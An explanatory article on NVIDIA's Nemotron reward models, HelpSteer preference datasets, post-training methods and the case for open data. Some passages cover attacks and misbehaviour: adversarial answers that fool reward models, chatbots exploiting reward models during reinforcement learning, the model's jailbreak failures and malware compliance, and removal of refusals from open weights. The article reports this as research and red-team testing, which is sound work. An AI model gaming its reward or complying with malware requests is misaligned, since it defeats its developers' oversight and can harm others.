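ExPO takes the change in a model's weights during a stage of training and moves the weights further in the same direction. Wang and colleagues used it to extend the change from the regression model to the combined one, and found by search how far to extend it. NVIDIA released the result as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which ranked first among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024.

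Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry are effectively tied, because differences of a few tenths of a point on RewardBench mean little. A score near 93 on this many tasks has a standard error of about half a point, and Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report. They later found that 42 of their prompts shared a seven-word phrase with a RewardBench prompt. Without those prompts, the combined model scored 93.3 instead of 93.7.

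The case for using both kinds of data is a little stronger because a control experiment also supports it. When Wang and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score stayed at 92.9. It improved only when they used the choices annotators had actually made. Written reasons were less useful. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1, while one trained to name it without explanation scored 90.0.

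Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton questioned the Bradley-Terry model on different grounds in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). They argued that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this by learning whether a single response was chosen or rejected. Across more than 12,000 experimental setups, they found that classifiers often did better than Bradley-Terry models. NVIDIA's comparison did not include such a classifier, so it doesn't test this result. Both papers suggest that the Bradley-Terry formula is convenient but not necessary.

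The two kinds of model still suit different jobs. A score of 3 from a regression model means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can use it to discard every training example below a threshold. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and have no fixed meaning.

Wang and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each of two algorithms. The model's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, which, like GRPO, uses the average reward of other responses instead of a critic. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, which had also become about a quarter longer. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

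### Feedback and edits

A reader can't tell from a correctness rating of 2 which sentence in a response is wrong. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to write two to ten sentences about each response. Other annotators then edited responses based on these comments. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries and regions took part. The data include comments on about 82,000 responses and edits of about 14,000.

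Wang and colleagues used this data to train two models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. A feedback model comments on a draft, and an edit model rewrites the draft using up to three of the comments. At first, the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, because human editors leave most of a text alone and copying is an easy way to imitate them. Wang and colleagues fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged drafts.

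The system runs while a chatbot is answering, and can improve another model's drafts without retraining that model. One round raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, but raised the stronger Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct only from 85.0 to 87.0. With eight drafts, many more comments on each and a reward model to pick the best result, the stronger model reached 91.0. Simply picking the best of 16 drafts, with similar compute, gave 88.5. Replacing the reward model with a newer one raised the score to 92.7, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in early 2025. R1's score is well within the confidence interval around 92.7.

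The comments seem to help mainly with hard questions. An edit model trained without them scored lower on Arena Hard (84.5 against 86.4) but higher on the simple requests in AlpacaEval (67.4 against 64.4). In a small blind test, human judges rated the full system's answer better for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

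### Preferences from specialists

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected choices between responses from the same pool. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor. General requests make up 46%, code 22%, other languages 20% and science and engineering 12%. The dataset covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, software engineering work experience for the code, and fluency for the other languages.

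By then, the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues called the benchmark "no longer relevant" for comparing them. In its mathematics tasks, the correct and incorrect answers are also formatted differently, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the format. GPT-4 supplied some of its Chat-Hard labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

They turned to two harder benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a good answer with a copy that contains an error, sometimes a single changed word, and varies the style of both. In its Hard tasks, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. JudgeBench tests whether a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones in areas such as logic, mathematics and coding.

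Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which had scored 94.1 on RewardBench, scored 92.2 on RM-Bench's Easy tasks and 48.0 on the Hard ones. It would have done slightly better by guessing. Wang and colleagues trained two new reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one on the English data and one on the multilingual data, and used all three for reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
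|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7 | 48.0 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The new data made reward models less dependent on style, some more than others. When the wrong answer changed from concise to long, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

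But neither benchmark ranked the three reward models in the same order as the chatbots they produced. The English model came first on JudgeBench and produced the best chatbot, but both benchmarks placed the multilingual model above Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Although the multilingual model was the hardest to mislead with length, it produced the smallest improvement on Arena Hard, from a starting score of 62.4. The chatbots finished in the same order on two other benchmarks. One possible reason for the mismatch is that language models judge the chatbot benchmarks and may favor long, well-formatted answers. Another is that each chatbot trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual one trained on different prompts. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

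Reward models that write a critique before giving a score did even better, reaching up to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench when averaging 32 attempts. Even one attempt takes more than 100 times as much computation as running an ordinary reward model, so these models are impractical for most reinforcement learning.

### Searching for mistakes

Benchmarks contain answers that somebody thought to include, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a chatbot to write answers unlike any of them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a language model to look for a reward model's mistakes. It earned the reward

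R₁(answer) − λ · R₂(answer),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model and λ is usually greater than 1. This applied only when R₁ scored the answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The attacker thus learned to write answers that R₁ rated highly and R₂ rated very poorly, a sign that R₁ was wrong.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best models on RewardBench, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. No human annotator would make these mistakes, but a model can make them despite a high RewardBench score.

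Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary answers marked as better, added the pairs to the training data, and trained the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning could also run for three times as many steps before the chatbot began to exploit the reward model. The longer training is the more useful result, because a reward model can resist the attack it was trained on and still fail against others. However, some of the experiments used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward in place of human judgment, and the same paper shows that this model is easily fooled.

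Two later NVIDIA methods make the criteria for a score more explicit. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns written feedback into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether code is readable, and trains reward models on them. In Branch-and-Rethink (2025), a reward model first picks the few criteria that matter most for a particular response, then examines the response again using those criteria.

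## How much of Nemotron's post-training is open, and what is the case for opening it?

Nemotron is the family of language models that NVIDIA trains with its own post-training software and reward models. In 2024, NVIDIA released the models, the human ratings and the method for generating synthetic data. In 2025, it also released 33 million training examples. The 2026 releases add pretraining data and detailed recipes, although NVIDIA still describes some of its data as internal. The main argument for this openness is that most developers otherwise lack preference data that is both good enough and legal to use commercially.

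### Nemotron-4 340B and its synthetic data

Nemotron-4 340B came out in June 2024 as a base model, a chat model and a reward model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the post-training data was synthetic. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half in HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's team said it relied on synthetic data because existing permissively licensed datasets were no longer good enough and collecting new human data was slow and expensive.

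The pipeline began with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, which generated prompts by listing broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about them. It then made each question more specific, because the first versions were usually very short. The team added real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These seem to have been harder, since Mixtral's answers to them received lower helpfulness scores on average.

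For SFT, a model generated both the user and assistant turns of three-turn conversations. The reward model scored each conversation, and the team discarded those below a threshold. For preference training, several models answered each prompt. If a prompt had a known answer, or a requirement that a program could check, such as "three paragraphs", the team used that to choose the better response. For other prompts, the team first used a language model to compare two responses, and later switched to the reward model's scores. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard tasks, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language model 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

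The ratings of about 10,000 response pairs helped label several hundred thousand synthetic pairs. This saves a lot of human work, but any mistake the reward model learned from its annotators can spread through the synthetic data.

The team repeated the process as the base model improved. Mixtral generated the data for the first intermediate chat model, which outperformed Mixtral and then generated the data for the next one.

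### From SFT to reward-aware preference optimization

Training on every skill at once caused conflicts, especially in coding, so the team split SFT into two stages. The model first trained on 800,000 coding examples, then on 200,000 examples of many kinds. The team then ran DPO on 160,000 pairs. This lowered the probability of good responses as well as bad ones, so the team added a small SFT loss on the good responses.

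DPO also ignores how much better one response is than the other. If both are good, it still pushes them apart and makes the model unlearn a good response. The team's remedy was reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which tries to match the gap between the two rewards. In the notation used earlier for DPO, let

a = β · [ln(p(A) / q(A)) − ln(p(B) / q(B))]

and let b = η · (r(A) − r(B)), where η sets the scale of the rewards. The loss is

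σ(b) · ln(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) · ln((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))).

The RPO loss is zero when a equals b. Suppose two safe answers about freezing rice have rewards of 3.5 and 3.1, and η is 1, so b is 0.4. If training raises a from 0.4 to 3, the DPO loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05 but the RPO loss rises from 0 to 0.58, so DPO encourages the change and RPO discourages it. When the reward gap is very large, σ(b) is close to 1 and the two losses are almost the same.

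The team ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, starting from the DPO model. The table gives scores after each stage. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests coding, and IFEval tests whether responses follow precise instructions.

| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
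| General SFT | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

The first round of RPO brought a large gain on IFEval, and the later rounds had mixed effects. That gain doesn't show that the RPO formula is better than DPO's, because RPO also used almost twice as many pairs and started from a better model. In a separate test on 136 prompts, human judges preferred the final model to a GPT-4 model from November 2023 in 28% of cases, preferred GPT-4 in 25% and called the rest ties.

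NVIDIA released all three models under its Open Model License, which lets others modify, distribute, and commercially use them. It also published training code, the prompts for generating synthetic data, and HelpSteer2. Its list of releases did not include the finished synthetic conversations and pairs. Another developer could rerun the pipeline, but would have to pay for the computation and get different examples.

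The alignment team's list begins with Shengyang Sun and Jiaqi Zeng, who are listed as equal contributors, and Kuchaiev is second to last. Sun is also the first author of a 2025 paper on RPO, and Kuchaiev is the last.

### Llama-Nemotron and its reasoning switch

The next major release was a set of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three models, Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion), which NVIDIA derived from Meta's Llama models. To make Super and Ultra, NVIDIA removed or shrank parts of the original networks, then trained the smaller networks to recover the lost quality.

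The models learned to reason mainly by distillation, here meaning SFT on a stronger model's responses. For mathematics, the team collected problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem 16 times, and the team kept only the solutions that reached the expected answer. For general requests, R1 generated several responses, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward helped select the good ones.

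Long reasoning wastes time on simple requests, so users can turn it off by putting "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. To teach the model to follow this setting, the team paired prompts with two responses, one with reasoning and one without, and labelled each with the matching instruction. The team later used reinforcement learning to reward the model for including or omitting reasoning as instructed.

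Ultra also had a long stage of reinforcement learning on science questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether they matched the known answer. The team removed questions that Super answered correctly at least 75% of the time and ordered the rest roughly from easier to harder. This stage took about 140,000 GPU hours, or ten days on 576 H100 GPUs.

| Benchmark | Ultra after SFT, reasoning on | Final Ultra, on | Final Ultra, off | DeepSeek-R1 |
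|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.4 | 76.0 | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 72.5 | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 88.8 |

The switch makes a large difference in mathematics and almost none in following instructions. The table also shows that Ultra trailed R1 on all three benchmarks after SFT alone. The team concluded that distillation limits a student to roughly its teacher's level, whereas the Nemotron-4 team had reported that a teacher doesn't limit how capable its student can become. The two findings are compatible because the Nemotron-4 models also had preference training, which gave them information that their teacher's responses did not contain.

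NVIDIA published what it calls the complete post-training dataset. Mathematics makes up 67% of the 33 million samples, code 31% and chat 0.12%. Only about 3.9 million samples include reasoning. Most of the improvement in chat came from a separate stage in which Super trained with RPO on HelpSteer2 prompts, using scores from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Two rounds of this training raised Super's Arena Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. A developer repeating this stage therefore needs the reward model and HelpSteer2 as well as the new dataset, and all three are public.

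Kuchaiev's contribution is clearer here than in 2024, since the report lists him under "Leadership" and marks him as a core contributor.

### The 2026 releases

NVIDIA has since built new base models of its own and released more of the material behind them:

| Release | Models | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Base, chat, reward | HelpSteer2 and prompts for generating data |
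| Llama-Nemotron (2025) | Three reasoning models and an intermediate version of Ultra | 33 million samples |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Base, post-trained, reward | A collection for SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning (October 2026) | Base, post-trained | Datasets and training recipes |

With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the reward model it used for RLHF, so outsiders can examine the scores that shaped the chatbot. The release also includes 173 billion tokens of recent code for pretraining.

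*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more elaborate recipe. For Super, NVIDIA trained separate teacher models for agent tasks, reasoning, vision and chat, then combined their skills in one student. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that subject calculates the probability of each token. Training then adjusts the student's probability for the token in proportion to

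ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).

A token that is twice as likely under the teacher as under the student gets a push of about 0.69, and one that is equally likely under both gets none. Human preferences enter mainly through the chat teacher, whose training included newly collected preference data. A reward model compared the chat teacher's responses with those of Google's Gemma 4 31B on several criteria. This teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of combination and 30% in the second.

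Some of Nemotron's post-training remains closed. The team trained a vision teacher on what it calls internal data and used an internal benchmark to measure progress in chat. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model from a Swiss research project that meets a stricter standard of openness. Every dataset behind that model is public, including the preference pairs, and a spreadsheet identifies the version of each.

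NVIDIA also changed licences, releasing Nemotron 3.5 Lightning under OpenMDW-1.1 instead of its own Open Model License. OpenMDW-1.1 is a permissive licence written for models and their accompanying materials.

Kuchaiev is listed as a contributor to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which gives an overview of that generation, and to the Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning report. The latter lists hundreds of names alphabetically, so it shows that he took part but not what he did.

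### The argument for open preference data

Kuchaiev has made the case for openness mainly in joint papers, most fully in the HelpSteer2 paper. In it, Wang and colleagues argue that developers outside the leading companies had three sources of preference data, all unsatisfactory.

Other developers could try to learn from the leading companies, but those companies disclosed very little. Even Meta, which publishes its models' weights, said only that Llama 2 used more than a million comparisons, and that Llama 3 used 10 million examples for SFT and preference training combined. Developers could use datasets built with GPT-4, such as UltraFeedback, but many model providers forbid using outputs to develop competing models, which creates a legal risk for companies. They could also use older datasets with permissive licences, but these were no longer good enough to train the best models.

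Wang and colleagues' experiments support the last point, since HelpSteer2 beat all three older datasets by a wide margin on RewardBench. Their comparison with other reward models suggests that the restrictions on GPT-4 data mattered too, because companies that avoided such data for legal reasons were giving up something useful. ArmoRM, a model with only 8 billion parameters trained with GPT-4 data, scored 90.8 overall, against 88.8 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The Llama model did better on the Chat-Hard tasks, by 80.3 to 76.8.

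This part of the argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now have strong open models to learn from. Llama-Nemotron's synthetic data came from models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Llama. But these models can't fully replace new human judgments, and NVIDIA was still collecting these judgments in 2026.

Other developers use what NVIDIA releases. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers took 12.7% of a pretraining mixture from NVIDIA's specialised and instruction-style datasets. This is good evidence that the data are useful for pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the human ratings are useful.

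### Prompts and inherited licences

HelpSteer2's licence, CC BY 4.0, allows commercial use with credit, but it does not settle every question about the dataset's contents. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT conversations, and Wang and colleagues removed ChatGPT's replies from these. About 29% of the samples have several turns, so an NVIDIA model wrote new replies to fill the gaps in them.

The dataset still contains the users' own words, however, and it is unclear whether sharing a conversation on a website amounts to agreeing to its commercial reuse. Annotators were told to skip anything with personal information, which reduces the privacy risk but does not settle the question of consent. Synthetic prompts would avoid the problem but lose the harder and more varied requests that real users make.

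NVIDIA's licence for Llama-Nemotron is permissive, but Meta's conditions also apply because the models derive from Llama. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that uses several open models, explains in its licence notes that anyone who redistributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use. A company that builds on Llama-Nemotron therefore has to check both sets of terms. Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning avoid this because they start from NVIDIA's own base models.

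### Who can afford to use it?

HelpSteer2 was expensive to make. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average, and every annotation then went through at least two human reviews. Few university groups could pay for this, which is a good reason for NVIDIA to share the result. But preference data becomes outdated quickly. HelpSteer came out in 2023, and by June 2024 its creators said it had become less relevant. Developers who rely on NVIDIA's data therefore need the company to keep releasing more.

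Open data are also of little use to someone without hardware. Running Nemotron-4 340B takes a server with eight H100 GPUs, even with the model's weights compressed to 8 bits, and pretraining it used up to 6,144 GPUs. Combining the teacher models for Nemotron 3.5 Super took 128 machines with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips.

Published responses can replace some of that computation. In early experiments, the Llama-Nemotron team found that smaller models learned less from reinforcement learning than from distillation, so it used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on Ultra. After SFT alone, the 8-billion-parameter Nano scored 53.5 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 25.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A group that can fine-tune a model of this size can benefit from R1's solutions without generating them or running reinforcement learning on hundreds of GPUs.

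### NVIDIA's interest

NVIDIA designs Nemotron to run well on the chips it sells. It sized Nemotron-4 340B to fit on one of its eight-GPU servers, and compressed Nemotron 3.5 Super into its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. On a GB200, the 4-bit version produces 2.43 times as much text per second as the 16-bit version.

Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, presents open models as something organisations can adapt with local data and run "on infrastructure they control". Kari Briski is another of the leaders named in the Llama-Nemotron report. Organisations that do this need hardware they own or control, and NVIDIA is a likely supplier. The political message depends on the audience. In October 2026, NVIDIA promoted its open models in Berlin as support for European sovereignty, and on 1 December it announced new ones in Washington "to advance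 U.S. technology leadership".

None of this makes the releases less useful. A dataset under CC BY 4.0 can train a model on any company's chips, and NVIDIA cannot easily withdraw the rights it has granted. The commercial motive also gives the company a reason to keep publishing, but it could decide that future data are worth more if kept private.

### Misuse

Open weights can also help people do harm. NVIDIA's own tests of Nemotron-4 340B found that it refused only some requests for malware help, and sometimes complied with one as direct as "Write me a virus". The testers did not check whether the code worked. The model passed fewer than 30% of the tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass safety training. On a broader set of unsafe prompts, it did about as well as Llama 3 70B Instruct. NVIDIA released the model with these weaknesses documented.

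Openness lets outsiders work on such problems. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance on the risks that businesses take on with open models, and NVIDIA and its partners released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for them. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes additional tests that pair a request the model should refuse with a similar, legitimate one it should fulfil. This catches models that appear safe only because they refuse everything. Scale AI then post-trained Nemotron to do better, and reports that each round needed little computation and preserved the model's general ability. Scale AI sells this service and supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, so it has an interest in the result.

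Such training protects businesses that want a safer model. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a person with the weights can train the refusals away, and NVIDIA cannot recall copies already downloaded.
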